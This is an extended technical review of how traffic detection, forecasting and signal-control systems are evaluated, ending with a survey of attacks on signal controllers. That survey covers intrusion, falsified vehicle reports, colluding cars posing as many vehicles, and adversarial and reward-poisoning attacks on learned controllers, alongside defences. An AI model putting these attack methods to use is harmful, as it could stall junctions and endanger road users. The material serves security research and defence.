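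The 2022 results were a surprise because an earlier version had done well in a trial on 13 kilometres of motorway. It raised about 59 alerts a day over 57 days, and 91 percent of those that staff could classify were genuine. National Highways then installed the system across the network, finishing six months early, and ORR found that the pace had left little chance to apply lessons along the way. The 2022 tests also counted an alert as false if a vehicle had stopped but needed no help, which explains part of the gap. A learned detector that does well at a vendor's pilot site could likewise perform worse when a city extends it to 50 junctions.

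The improvement in 2023 followed a software upgrade, but National Highways changed its test method at the same time. The new method excludes any alert that the footage cannot fully confirm, for instance because the camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. That removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts. On those numbers alone, the true share of false alerts could have been anywhere from 1 to 86 percent. ORR challenged the company, which rescored three schemes before and after the upgrade under both methods and found an improvement each time. ORR's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than the year before. The upgrade almost certainly worked, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Anyone who updates a learned detector should score the old and new versions on the same footage under the same rules.

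Unconfirmed alerts remain common, making up 2,092 of 3,129 alerts across the 19 schemes whose 2025 results ORR's report lists individually. National Highways has been working on video analytics to extend the tests beyond 24 hours, which would mean using a learned model to check the radar's detections. Cameras and radar fail for different reasons, so this is better than checking a sensor against its own data, which made the speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 look better than it was. People would still need to check a sample of the model's results.

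National averages also hide weak sites. In 2025, six of the 25 schemes missed the detection target. On one section of the M1, the system detected 22 of 29 stopped vehicles, or 76 percent. With so few events, its true rate could be between about 58 and 88 percent, but the section had also missed the target in the two previous years. *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) reported that a third of the schemes tested in 2024 fell short.

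Performance can also decline after a good test. In 2023, the first three schemes to receive the software upgrade detected 91 to 97 percent of stopped vehicles, according to ORR. One of them, on the M20, detected 77 percent (49 of 64) in 2025, a drop probably too large to be chance.

The wording of a requirement also matters. National Highways' specification requires that the time to detect "shall not exceed 20 seconds", but the target applies to the average. In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, 88 percent of them within 20 seconds. About 75 percent of all stops therefore produced an alert in time. Highways Magazine, a trade journal, applied the limit to the individual schemes tested in 2023 and found that fewer than half reached 80 percent and the worst reached 47 percent.

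### Camera software on American motorways

US states are still deciding how to buy and evaluate incident detection systems that use machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a study for Louisiana, lists such detection among more than 60 uses of AI in state transport departments. California is writing specifications for software that would analyse footage from its roadside cameras, and the project is scheduled to finish at the end of December (Caltrans, 2026).

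The Florida trial is the most detailed recent evaluation. The state's transport department funded it, and researchers ran the three commercial systems on six existing cameras in Broward County for about six weeks. Each vendor chose its own settings, and the researchers checked every alert against the video.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped-vehicle alerts a day | 3.5 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
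| False alerts outside peak hours | 29 percent | 56 percent | 41 percent |
| False alerts in peak hours | 44 percent | 59 percent | 81 percent |
| Genuine alerts in the whole trial | 107 | 157 | 27 |

All three would fail England's limit of 15 percent by a wide margin. Scaled up to 200 cameras, they would produce roughly 41, 133 and 44 false stopped-vehicle alerts a day, fewer than in the worked example but of a similar order. The trial did not count the incidents each system missed, so it gives no detection rate. A 2016 pilot in Texas did count them, and found that another product caught only 14 percent of the events that people noticed on the same cameras.

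Stop-and-go traffic caused 48 of System 1's 56 false alerts, because the software mistook queued cars for broken-down ones. On England's motorways, a fixed rule suppresses stopped-vehicle alerts when traffic moves at 40 miles per hour or less. A perfect version of that rule would have cut the share of System 1's alerts that were false from 34 percent to about 7 percent. It would also have suppressed alerts for any genuine breakdown in a queue, where the danger of a high-speed collision is lower.

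Genuine alerts were not always useful. Most concerned vehicles on the shoulder or in work zones, and only a few concerned blocked lanes, which partly explains why the state's incident database contained at most about a quarter of the genuine alerts. The share of alarms that count as "real" therefore depends on which events an agency wants reported. In Texas, 24 percent of the alerts were false and another 20 percent were true but of no operational interest.

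The systems' speed advantage is uncertain. Their median lead over the operators' own records was 2 to 12 minutes, but this was based on only 3 to 13 incidents per system. Compared with reports from the navigation app Waze, the median difference was about a minute or less either way. Coverage is a bigger limitation, because each system monitored only 200 to 700 feet of road per camera. Urban cameras stand about a mile apart, so software on the existing cameras would cover 4 to 13 percent of the motorway.

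The three systems differed more in their alerts for pedestrians on the motorway. None of System 3's 29 pedestrian alerts was false, while about four in five of the other systems' peak-hour pedestrian alerts were. But System 3 performed worst of the three on stopped vehicles at peak hours, so an agency has to test each kind of alert separately.

National Highways has also tried camera software. It told Highways Magazine that winter light and weather reduced the software's performance "very slightly", but it kept radar as its preferred method (*National Highways drops smart motorway safety option*).

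### What operators add

Operators who check alarms can reject false ones, but they cannot recover incidents that the detector missed. In the worked example, the detector catches 18 of the 20 incidents, and each real alarm the operators reject by mistake lowers that number.

Operators make more mistakes when they have more alarms to handle. The example's 306 alarms a day would arrive about five minutes apart on average. National Highways requires its operators to classify 95 percent of alerts within 90 seconds, and spending 90 seconds on each of the example's alarms would take nearly eight hours a day. In 2022, when three quarters of alerts were false, the English control rooms classified fewer than 70 percent in time, and bursts of hundreds of alerts sometimes overwhelmed staff. If operators in the example responded promptly to only 70 percent of true alarms, about 13 of the 20 incidents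 would get a quick response.

Another effect is alarm fatigue, in which people who have dismissed many false alarms begin to dismiss or ignore real ones. ORR warned of lost confidence and missed alerts, but the English figures show only slow responses, not whether anyone wrongly dismissed a real alert. A control room could test this by adding recorded clips of real incidents to the queue and counting how many its operators confirm.

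Operators may also rely too heavily on a detector that is usually right, and assume that the road is clear when it raises no alert. In the 2025 English tests, 140 of the 926 stopped vehicles raised no alert, and on Florida's motorways the software would have no view of most of the road. The published evidence is about overload, so the extent of over-reliance is unknown. An agency could measure it by recording how long operators take to find incidents that the detector missed, before and after installation. It should also keep separate sources, such as emergency calls, patrols and the English system that detects queues forming.

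In England, when the radar raises an alert, the system automatically puts "Report of obstruction" on signs upstream. An operator then looks through a camera and decides whether to close the lane with a red X. A false warning does little harm by itself because it is quick and easy to withdraw, while a needless lane closure disrupts traffic. The design still depends on a low share of false alerts, because drivers who repeatedly see warnings about an empty road have reason to stop believing them. In 2022, about three in four alerts were false.

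The human check adds most when operators have information that the detector lacked. Operators in England check radar alerts with a camera, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. In Florida, the software and the operator use the same camera, so although a person can easily tell glare from a car, a dirty lens hinders both the operator and the software. Moving the camera also confuses software that expects a fixed view. System 2 raised 637 of its 978 stopped-vehicle alerts while a camera was away from its usual position. Many of those 637 were false or were set off by operators zooming in on an incident they already knew about.

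## Forecasts used to plan roads and signal plans

Detectors measure current traffic, but planners also need figures for streets without detectors and for future years, which learned models increasingly supply. The most common product is a volume estimate, usually given as annual average daily traffic, the number of vehicles in a year divided by 365. Short-term forecasts cover the next minutes, hours or day, and engineers use them for signal plans and incident response. Long-range demand forecasts predict how much traffic a road will carry in ten or twenty years. Synthetic scenarios are invented traffic patterns for testing designs in a simulator.

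A control error is a wrong decision about the lights or signs, and it usually shows up quickly. The conflict monitor trips after about half a second of conflicting greens, and drivers complain about a bad split of green time the same week. A forecast error is a wrong number that people act on later, and no device in the signal cabinet checks it against actual traffic. An engineer can replace a bad signal plan in an afternoon, but an error in a forecast used to set the width of a road that opens in six years can stay hidden until long after the road is built.

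Suppose a new road is forecast to carry 27,000 vehicles a day, with a tenth of them in the busiest hour and 60 percent of those in the busier direction. That is 1,620 vehicles an hour in that direction, which fits in one lane if a lane carries about 1,800. If the forecast is 7,400 vehicles a day too low, the true figure is 2,064 an hour, and that direction needs a second lane. The national demand model described below has an average error of 7,400 vehicles a day.

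### Traffic estimated from phones and vehicles

Some phones and vehicles report their position as they travel. A data company matches these position traces to roads, counts them, and scales up the counts by comparing them with physical counters. Scaling is difficult because the share of vehicles reporting their position varies. *Harnessing Floating Car Data, Traffic Camera Observations, and Network Flow Analysis* (2026) found that raw trace counts were too low at all four times of day it examined, by varying amounts. Suppose 4 percent of 1,000 cars report in the morning and 2 percent of 200 cars report at night, producing 40 and 4 traces. Multiplying both counts by 25 gives the correct morning figure but only 100 cars at night, half the true number.

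*Fusing Cellular Network Data and Tollbooth Counts for Urban Traffic Flow Estimation* (2026) points out that data from phone networks cover more people but don't separate modes of travel or types of vehicle. A bus with 40 passengers can look like 40 separate movements. The paper combines the phone data with tollbooth counts, which are accurate but exist at only a few points.

Three comparisons with physical counts show how the error depends on road size. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute checked StreetLight Data's 2019 estimates at 442 permanent counters for MnDOT, Minnesota's transport department. Jurado, Wemmert and Reiminger (2026), in *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital*, trained a neural network to estimate hourly traffic throughout Paris, where only 4.9 percent of road segments have counters. The Metrolina Regional Model Team's *Validation* covers a demand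 model for the area around Charlotte, North Carolina.

| Estimates | Error on busier roads | Error on quieter roads |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, daily traffic | 8–10 percent (over 10,000 vehicles a day) | 42 percent (under 1,000 a day) |
| Paris, hourly traffic in districts treated as having no counters | About 20 percent (motorways and ring road) | 45–50 percent (ordinary streets) |
| Charlotte area, daily traffic | 23 percent (25,000–50,000 a day) | 56 percent (up to 10,000 a day) |

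The rows are not directly comparable, partly because the Charlotte figures use a measure that gives large misses extra weight. But all three show larger percentage errors at lower traffic volumes, partly because a miss of 100 vehicles is 1 percent of 10,000 but 20 percent of 500.

Small roads also have too few tracked people. Suppose 3 percent of drivers carry a phone that reports its location, and every driver passes twice a day. A road with 20,000 vehicles a day has 10,000 drivers, about 300 of them tracked, and that number varies by chance by about 6 percent. A lane with 500 vehicles a day has 250 drivers, seven or eight of them tracked, and that number varies by about 36 percent. Measuring for longer hardly helps, because the same few residents drive past all year. The error is larger where fewer people carry such phones, which may include areas with many older or poorer residents.

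Finally, models have few traffic counts from small roads to learn from. Paris has 59 counters on its local streets and 15,698 local segments without one. A model therefore predicts traffic typical of similar roads, which overestimates traffic on the quietest ones. Jurado and colleagues found this in Paris, and the Minnesota evaluation found significant overestimation on roads with fewer than about 2,500 to 5,000 vehicles a day.

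Overestimating traffic can affect safety decisions. If a lane carries 700 vehicles a day and the estimate is 1,000, its crash rate per vehicle looks 30 percent lower than it is, and the lane drops down the list of roads that need attention. For signal timing, a similar error on a quiet side street often does no harm, because the minimum green and the pedestrian crossing time already exceed what the cars need. The Paris estimates have a different limitation for signal timing, because they add both directions together. A total of 1,000 vehicles an hour could be 500 each way or 800 one way and 200 the other, and those need different timings.

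The counts used for checking also contain errors. According to FHWA, the official yearly figure for many American roads comes from a count lasting between a few hours and a week, which analysts scale up using data from permanent counters on similar roads. In Minnesota, the overestimation was larger at the 265 sites with short counts than at the permanent counters. Errors in the short counts may explain some of that difference, but the overestimation also appeared at the permanent counters, so the bias is real.

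### Ways a validation can flatter a model

A traffic model's total can be accurate even when its estimates for individual roads are not, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In the Charlotte model's smallest group, 2,063 roads, the total was within 3 percent of the counts, but the typical error on a single road was 56 percent.

Bellisardi, Mizzi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna in *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources*. They simulated a day's traffic from phone records, road sensors and GPS traces. The simulated total was within 1 percent of the counts in winter and 10 percent in summer. The simulation also ranked roads from quiet to busy better than a rule that gave every road the median for its type. But its error on individual roads was about the same as that of simple predictors.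 It could help a region decide which corridors to study, but an engineer designing one junction would still need a traffic count there.

The phone records cover only one operator's customers, so the team used half the road sensors to scale the number of trips. They kept the other half out of that step, but acknowledge that those sensors influenced some modelling choices, so the test was not fully independent.

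The test data must be new to the model. The Eastern Transportation Coalition (TETC), a partnership of US transport agencies, tested four vendors at 263 locations in its *Initial TDM Validation Activity North Carolina Volume Study* (2023). The vendors already had access to most of that year's counts, so the test of their yearly averages partly measured whether they could reproduce data they held. An earlier blind test, TETC's *Initial TDM Validation Activity Volume & Travel Time Study* (2023), avoided this problem, but the coalition decided not to publish results for individual vendors, so the study is less useful to a city choosing between them.

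Test data can also leak into the training data by accident. Several Paris counters can carry an identical series of numbers, because the city publishes one series per road section. If one of these counters is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can copy the answer. Jurado and colleagues therefore merged the counters into 790 groups before splitting them into training and test sets. The average error was a quarter of the mean flow at a hidden counter in a district with other counters, and a third when they hid a whole district. The second figure is the better guide for a city with few counters.

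### From population to traffic on one road

Long-range forecasts cannot rely on recent traffic data as volume estimates do, so they have to start from what causes traffic. *Interpretable long-term traffic modelling on national road networks using theory-informed deep learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepDemand, a model that estimates daily traffic on individual sections of England's motorways and trunk roads.

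1. The program builds a map of the road network and gives each section a travel time, its length divided by its speed limit or, where the map has no limit, by a typical speed for that type of road.
2. It attaches census and other data, such as residents by age, jobs by industry and car ownership, to areas of about 1,000 to 1,500 people.
3. For the road section in question, it searches up to an hour's drive in both directions. Areas that the upstream search reaches first count as origins, and areas that the downstream search reaches first count as destinations.
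4. It keeps a pair of areas only if the fastest route between them uses the section.
5. A neural network scores how many trips each pair could produce. Another multiplies the score by a fraction that falls with travel time, from 0.97 at 15 minutes to 0.09 at 45.
6. The program adds up the results for all pairs to get a sum S, and the estimated daily traffic is 100√S.

Training adjusts the networks in step 5 until the estimates match counts on 5,088 road sections. The table gives R², the share of the variation between roads that a model explains, where 1 is perfect. A random forest combines many decision trees. A gravity model is a traditional formula that estimates more trips between two places when they are larger and fewer when the travel time between them is longer.

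| Model | Roads used in training | Other roads, chosen at random | Roads in a region left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Gravity model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| DeepDemand | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Of the three models, the random forest performs best on its own training data and worst in a new region. DeepDemand still performs well there, probably because its structure follows how trips arise. However, its average error is 7,406 vehicles a day, or 29 percent of the 25,243 vehicles the roads carry on average.

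None of the steps uses the number of lanes, so the model's estimate for a road is the same before and after a widening. In step 4, if a new bypass is even one second faster for a pair of towns, every trip between them moves to it. Under step 6, 10 percent more potential trips between every pair adds only 4.9 percent to the traffic, whether the road is congested or empty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed route choice may oversimplify what drivers do in congestion, and that the model gives no measure of uncertainty.

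Using official population projections, the model also predicted that growth would concentrate on motorways and main corridors between large cities. The validation doesn't test this use directly. Each road has a single traffic figure, the median of its yearly averages from 2017 to 2024, so the model was fitted to differences between places, not changes over time. The forecast assumes that a town that grows will develop the traffic patterns of a town that is already large. That may be roughly right, but a lasting rise in working from home, for example, would reduce commuting without changing the number of jobs in an area.

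### When the forecast changes the traffic

Suppose a road carries 4,000 cars an hour at the peak, which is also its capacity, and planners forecast 5,600 in ten years. A standard planning formula, from the former US Bureau of Public Roads, gives the travel time as

T = T₀ (1 + 0.15 (q/c)⁴)

where T₀ is the time on an empty road, here 10 minutes, q the traffic and c the capacity. With 5,600 cars the trip takes 15.8 minutes. The forecast jam persuades the agency to add lanes that raise the capacity to 6,000.

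A wider road attracts drivers from other routes, as better signal timing can. It also attracts people who used to travel at other times of day or by bus, and some people make trips they would not have made before. The last row assumes that the number of trips is inversely proportional to travel time, so halving the time would double the trips. The row above it assumes a weaker response.

| Case | Cars an hour | Travel time (minutes) | Saving (minutes) |
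|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 5,600 | 15.8 | |
| Widening, same traffic | 5,600 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Widening, weaker response | 6,430 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Widening, stronger response | 6,950 | 12.7 | 3.1 |

The stronger response removes a third of the predicted saving. The widening may still be worthwhile, since the extra drivers benefit too, but the signals at the end of the road receive 1,350 more cars an hour than their plans were designed for. The size of the response on a real road depends on the alternatives drivers have.

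The later count is also hard to interpret because the forecast can affect it. If a planner had forecast 6,950 and the agency had widened the road because of it, the count would match the forecast exactly, but without the widening, traffic would have been 5,600.

Short-term forecasts can look wrong because operators acted on them. For example, a model predicts a jam at 5 pm, operators lengthen a green light, and no jam forms. Simply comparing the forecast with the observed traffic records a false alarm, and a model retrained on that day's data would learn that the afternoon's traffic pattern doesn't lead to a jam. Recording what operators did after each forecast lets an analyst exclude such days or analyze them separately.

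Accuracy on past data does not show that a model can predict the effect of changing a road, because the data describe the roads as they were. Agencies tend to widen roads that are already busy, so a model given the number of lanes will learn that wider roads carry more traffic and may exaggerate the effect of adding a lane. DeepDemand does not use the number of lanes, so it predicts that adding one has no effect. Both models could still be accurate on roads held out of training.

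*Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) notes that many short-term models predict future traffic from past traffic and are not designed to predict how travel times would change if the same drivers took different routes. The model it proposes takes the routes as an input.

Road closures offer an easy way to test traffic forecasts because they are frequent and an agency can compare the forecast detours with traffic counts within days. Smart Cities Dive describes Closure Impacts, a StreetLight Data tool that forecasts how closing a road or lane will affect traffic. Closures can test predictions of how drivers reroute, but not of the new trips that a wider road may attract over several years. Researchers have to test those by comparing widened roads with similar roads that stayed the same, as in the crash studies of adaptive signals.

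### Generated scenarios

Generative models produce new data that resemble their training data. *FloGAN* (2025) generates trips between parts of a simulated city for a given future pattern of land use, so that a planner can see how a new housing district might affect the roads. TRB's *GenAI-Enabled Automated Traffic Simulation Management* (2026) describes a US-funded project that applies generative AI to the simulation itself. The project is due to finish in March 2028, and its listed subjects include validation.

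Researchers can compare generated trips for today's city with real ones, but there are no counts for a district that has not been built. Generated scenarios are useful for exploring whether a design copes with many different conditions, but they are weak evidence of what will happen. Generating 100 of them does not strengthen that evidence if they all share one wrong assumption about how many residents own cars. When a tool fills in details that the planner left out, the assessor needs a list of those details. *FloGAN* states that practical planning will also require measures of the uncertainty in both the land-use assumptions and the generated trips.

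### Checking forecasts before and after construction

*Empowering Scenario Planning with Artificial Intelligence* (Hao, Wang and Chen, 2024) calls the conventional approach "project-and-plan", in which planners choose one expected future and build for it. In the widening example, an agency that requires a saving of at least 4 minutes would approve the scheme based on the single figure of 4.6 minutes. A range of 3.1 to 4.6 minutes would show that the decision depends on how drivers respond, which the agency could study before building. It could also try retiming the signals first, which is easy to undo.

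Buyers can check a published range against traffic counts. Geotab's *How does Altitude validate AADT accuracy?* says that the company gives a 90 percent prediction interval for each road segment, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. At 200 counted roads, about 180 counts should fall inside their intervals. If only 150 do, the intervals are too narrow. Quiet roads need a separate check because they could account for most of the misses even when the overall figure looks right. Geotab also withholds estimates that fail its internal checks, so a buyer should ask which roads are missing.

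Traffic volume estimates are the easiest to check after the fact. Jurado and colleagues trained their model on data from 2022 to 2025, froze it, and tested it on data from January to August 2026. Its error stayed close to that of earlier years.

For a long-range forecast, the agency has to store the model version, the assumptions, and the predictions with and without the new road. Some years after the road opens, it can rerun the stored model with the actual population and fuel prices. If the result matches the traffic counts, the error came from the projected inputs; otherwise, it came from the model. Without the stored version, the agency cannot tell which was wrong and may repeat the mistake in the next design.

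All of these checks need physical counts. The evaluation for MnDOT recommended introducing estimates from phones and vehicles in phases while keeping the permanent counters. If an agency removes counters to save money because the estimates look accurate, it can no longer tell when they become inaccurate.

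## Deliberate manipulation of signals and their data

Broken detectors and unfamiliar traffic mislead a controller by accident, but an attacker does so deliberately and can choose the junction, the hour and the direction of the error. An intrusion is a break-in to equipment such as the signal controller or its radio link. A falsified-data attack sends false traffic reports to a working controller, which acts on them without the equipment having been broken into. An adversarial attack exploits the way a particular neural network responds to its inputs.

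A driver who wants a green light could log in to the controller and order one, which is intrusion. The driver could also falsify data by having the car report itself as ten cars. In an adversarial attack, the driver would work out which small change to the reported queues makes the particular neural network controlling the signal choose the driver's phase.

| | Intrusion | Falsified data | Adversarial attack |
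|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | A way into the network | Roughly how the controller uses reports | How the network responds, from its code or a copy |
| What the attacker must control | A controller, radio link or sign | At least one source of traffic data | Some of the network's inputs, or its training data |
| Harm that can follow | Signals stuck, flashing or badly timed across a network | Long delays, often for one road | The same delays, possibly much longer |

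### Intrusions into signal equipment

The most detailed public evidence on the security of ordinary signal networks is *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014), a field study by a University of Michigan team. With a road agency's permission, the team examined a network of just under 100 signals, none of them run by a learned model. The radio links were unencrypted, the devices still had the manufacturers' default passwords, and the controllers had a known software flaw. The team changed the lights at a real junction on command. Access at one point was enough to reach every junction on the network.

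The conflict monitor limited what the team could do. It would have put the junction into flashing operation if they had set conflicting greens or a yellow shorter than the minimum length. Its list of permitted combinations was wired into a circuit board, so nobody could change it remotely. But it would not have prevented red on every approach, very short greens or poor coordination between junctions. An intruder could also trip the monitor deliberately. Because a technician has to reset it on site, signals could go out of service faster than the agency could restore them.

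FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) warned agencies that such attacks make safety depend on the conflict monitor. It told them to replace default passwords, turn on encryption, disable unused services and keep logs, which mostly takes staff time. Those steps would have blocked much of what the Michigan team did. The Michigan study covers one agency twelve years ago, so it can't show how common the weaknesses are now, but serious flaws have been found since. SecurityWeek reported one with the maximum severity score in a controller examined during a German city's security audit. The auditors told the vendor in July 2019, and customers received a patch the following April.

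Intrusions by real offenders have rarely changed the lights. The best-known exception was an inside job in 2006, when two Los Angeles traffic engineers disrupted signals at four busy junctions during a labour dispute. Most other cases involve equipment near the lights:

- In March 2026, someone made a crossing in Denver play an insult to President Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Hijack Denver Crosswalk Signals To Blast Vile Anti-Trump Rant At Pedestrians* (2026). This is less harmless than it sounds, since blind pedestrians rely on the audio to know when to cross.
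- In July 2026, a road sign near Barcelona displayed a hacker's name. The hacker claimed control of 38 signs, but Dataminr's *Alleged Root-Level Compromise of DGT Traffic Signage* (2026) finds good evidence for only one.
- Intruders have also reached traffic cameras, in Washington in 2017 and more recently in Iran, the subject of Court-Dobson (2026), in *How did Iran's traffic cameras get hacked?*.
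- Ransomware attacks in Colorado in 2018 left signals untouched, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Hackers Could Cause Chaos on America's Roads and Railways* (2018).

None of these incidents involved a learned controller, but this is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe from intruders, because few cities use them and agencies have reasons not to disclose security problems. Austin, Texas, for example, kept the results of its 2011 signal security audit confidential.

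### One car against a handwritten algorithm

Another Michigan team, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), showed in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* how much damage false data can do without any break-in to the signals. They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG estimates when connected vehicles will arrive from the position and speed they broadcast by radio, then uses a hand-written algorithm to search for the signal plan with the least total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had cut delay by 26.6 percent.

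The attacker in this study has one car, parked near the junction, and controls its radio unit. The car has a valid digital certificate, so the attacker cannot pose as another vehicle but can misstate the car's position and speed. The attacker also knows the junction's layout and I-SIG's code, which is public.

In simulation, the false reports raised total delay by up to 68.1 percent. I-SIG had cut delay by 26.6 percent, so at worst the false reports left delay 23.4 percent higher than it would have been without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

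The team traced the large effect of one car among a hundred to the small roadside computers, which could plan only two stages ahead (a stage is the main street's or the side street's turn to go). With so short a horizon, the algorithm first minimized the number of cars left unserved, so a single late arrival could determine the plan. When every car was connected, planning five stages ahead nearly removed the problem, and delay rose by only 4.8 percent.

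However, most roads will have a mixture of connected and ordinary cars for decades. In mixed traffic, I-SIG must estimate how many ordinary cars are queuing, and false reports can inflate that estimate. When 25 to 75 percent of cars were connected, the attack on the five-stage version raised delay by 133 to 193 percent, far more than the attack on the two-stage version. Lengthening the planning horizon alone would therefore have left I-SIG more exposed during the transition.

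These figures come from a simulation of a real junction, using traffic counted from video. In one run, after about 19 minutes of continuous false reports, the left-turn queue overflowed its lane and blocked cars going straight. From then on, 22 percent of arriving vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. Nobody has shown this on a street. The result still shows that the vulnerability does not depend on machine learning, since any controller that trusts what vehicles report about themselves has it to some degree.

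### How much an attacker needs against a learned controller

Research on attacks against learned controllers first assumed powerful attackers and has moved towards weak ones. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, sort the earlier work by what the attacker needs. Xu and colleagues' attack is among the most demanding. It requires access to the network's weights (its trained numbers) and the power to directly alter the traffic data the controller acts on, neither of which a driver has.

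*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) describes an attack by a group of cooperating cars without access to the model. In a simulation of Monaco with 30 signals and 493 vehicles, each of 30 colluding cars could report itself as up to ten vehicles. The colluding cars trained their own policies to decide how many to report. Their average wait fell by 92.5 percent, from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while the other vehicles' average wait rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds.

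The colluders' trips became about 14 seconds shorter, and the other 463 drivers' trips about 16 seconds longer. In total, the other drivers lost roughly 18 seconds for every second the colluders saved, though this ratio is approximate because the harm to others varied widely between the five runs. Training also mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests, since colluders who simply claimed to be ten cars every time cut their wait by 87 percent.

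In 2022, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues studied attacks that use fake vehicles, which are identities with no car behind them. The attacker needs no access to the model but needs information from beyond a single approach road. Saleh and colleagues compare the requirements of this attack with those of others, but they do not compare the delays the attacks cause. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) simulated fake vehicles at three junctions run by a learned controller. The fake vehicles substantially affected real drivers' waiting times even when the attacker did not use the best strategy.

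The attack that Saleh and colleagues describe requires the least knowledge and access. The attacker knows the traffic on one approach road, can see which phase is running, and can only add false cars to that road's count. The target is a PPO controller, the kind of learned policy described earlier, at one simulated junction based on Cologne. The table gives average waits when the attacker can add up to ten false cars in each of the road's two lanes.

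| Attacker | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Adds a random number of false cars | 9.8 |
| Trains a copy of the controller by watching the lights from one road | 15.4 |
| Has the real network's weights, but can only add cars on one road | 17.0 |
| Knows nothing and always adds the maximum | 17.5 |
| Has the weights and can alter every input, on every road | 56.4 |

With up to 20 false cars per lane, the attacker with the copied controller raised the average wait to 27.2 seconds. The false reports mainly lengthened the green lights on the attacker's own road. At ten false cars per lane, that road's share of green time rose from 46 to 66 percent, and its wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. Waits on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

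Attackers who knew the model did almost no more harm than those who did not, so a city cannot protect itself by keeping the model secret. Random errors did much less harm than deliberate errors of the same maximum size. Good results with noisy detectors are therefore weak evidence that a controller can resist attack.

The controller in the table was among the more vulnerable ones. Across five controllers trained separately using the same method, ten false cars per lane raised the average wait to 11.9 seconds. The "single" attacker is either a compromised device that reports the whole road's count or one transmitter using many fake identities; the paper does not claim that one car with one certificate could pass for 20.

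Stern and Kiani (2026) tested false counts at four simulated junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, in the federally funded study *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*. They found that learned control left fewer vehicles stopped than fixed timing in normal conditions, but its performance declined as the attack grew stronger. They trained their controllers on about 100 minutes of simulated traffic, compared with thousands of hours for the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues studied, and more training might have made the controllers more robust. They argue more broadly that engineers can calculate how far bad data will degrade a traditional actuated controller but have no such bound for learned controllers.

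Few of these attacks depend on the controller being learned. An attacker who claims to be ten cars would also fool max pressure, a handwritten rule that gives green to the road with the greater excess of reported cars. The attack in the last row of the table comes closest to exploiting a weakness specific to neural networks. The attacker uses the network's weights to calculate the most damaging input, and can erase real cars as well as add false ones. This requires control over data from the entire junction, and an attacker with that control could also do great harm at a junction run by a handwritten rule.

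Attacks on training are more distinctive of systems that learn. Ren and colleagues falsify the reward, so the controller learns the wrong behavior. A frozen policy is immune to this once installed, but a policy that keeps learning on the street could keep behaving badly after the false data stops. This adds a security reason for freezing policies.

### Why the safety layer limits collisions more than gridlock

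In the traffic jam that Chen and colleagues simulated, every green stayed within the minimum and maximum durations that the hardware enforces, and every change included the full yellow and red. Traffic stopped because these permitted greens repeatedly went to the wrong roads.

A conflict monitor can recognise conflicting greens by checking the state of the lamps at a single instant against a short list of permitted combinations. This check does not detect jams, since red on every approach is the safest combination on the list and stops all traffic. A rule against jams would have to compare the greens with the number of cars waiting, which is the number the attacker falsifies.

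The safety layer doesn't prevent every collision either. An intruder who can edit the timing settings may be able to shorten a yellow without tripping the monitor. An attacker who can only cause delay can still get someone hurt, because jams bring the dangers of long waits and queues described earlier and can trap an ambulance. These harms are slower and less certain than a crash between two streams that both have green.

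### Which attacks survive each defence

A digital signature proves that a message came from a device with a valid certificate, which shuts out anyone without one, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. The attack on I-SIG succeeded even under the assumption that authentication worked perfectly.

Authentication is more effective against invented vehicles, provided that each car can use only one identity at a time. The colluders in Monaco depended on each car holding several certificates. Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification but note that privacy concerns make it difficult, since a permanent identity would let others track the car. Even strict certification would not stop a compromised roadside device from reporting a false count for the whole road.

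A camera or loop detector can show whether reported cars exist. Shen, Wan and colleagues built such a check for I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Roadside cameras cover about 100 metres, but vehicle radio reaches more than 300, so the program starts from the cars the cameras detect and works outwards. It estimates where each car beyond the cameras should be, using a standard formula for the gap that drivers leave to the car in front, and scores each reported position by its distance from that estimate. It then removes each of the five most suspicious cars in turn and recalculates the signal plan. If removing a car sharply cuts the predicted delay, the program flags that car.

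In simulation, the check caught at least 95 percent of the attacked signal plans and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the unattacked ones. I-SIG made roughly 90 plans an hour in these tests, so each junction would have about six false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to about one an hour, but the check then caught 70 to 79 percent of attacked plans when 25 to 75 percent of cars were connected.

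The stricter setting is probably better because jams take time to build. There are about 30 plans in 20 minutes, and the check would flag around 21 of them during an attack and usually none otherwise. A rule that waits for five flags in 20 minutes would catch the attack early and rarely raise a false alarm. It could still raise one when an honest driver behaves oddly for a while, such as by stopping in an empty lane to wait for a gap in the next lane, which caused many of the errors in the tests.

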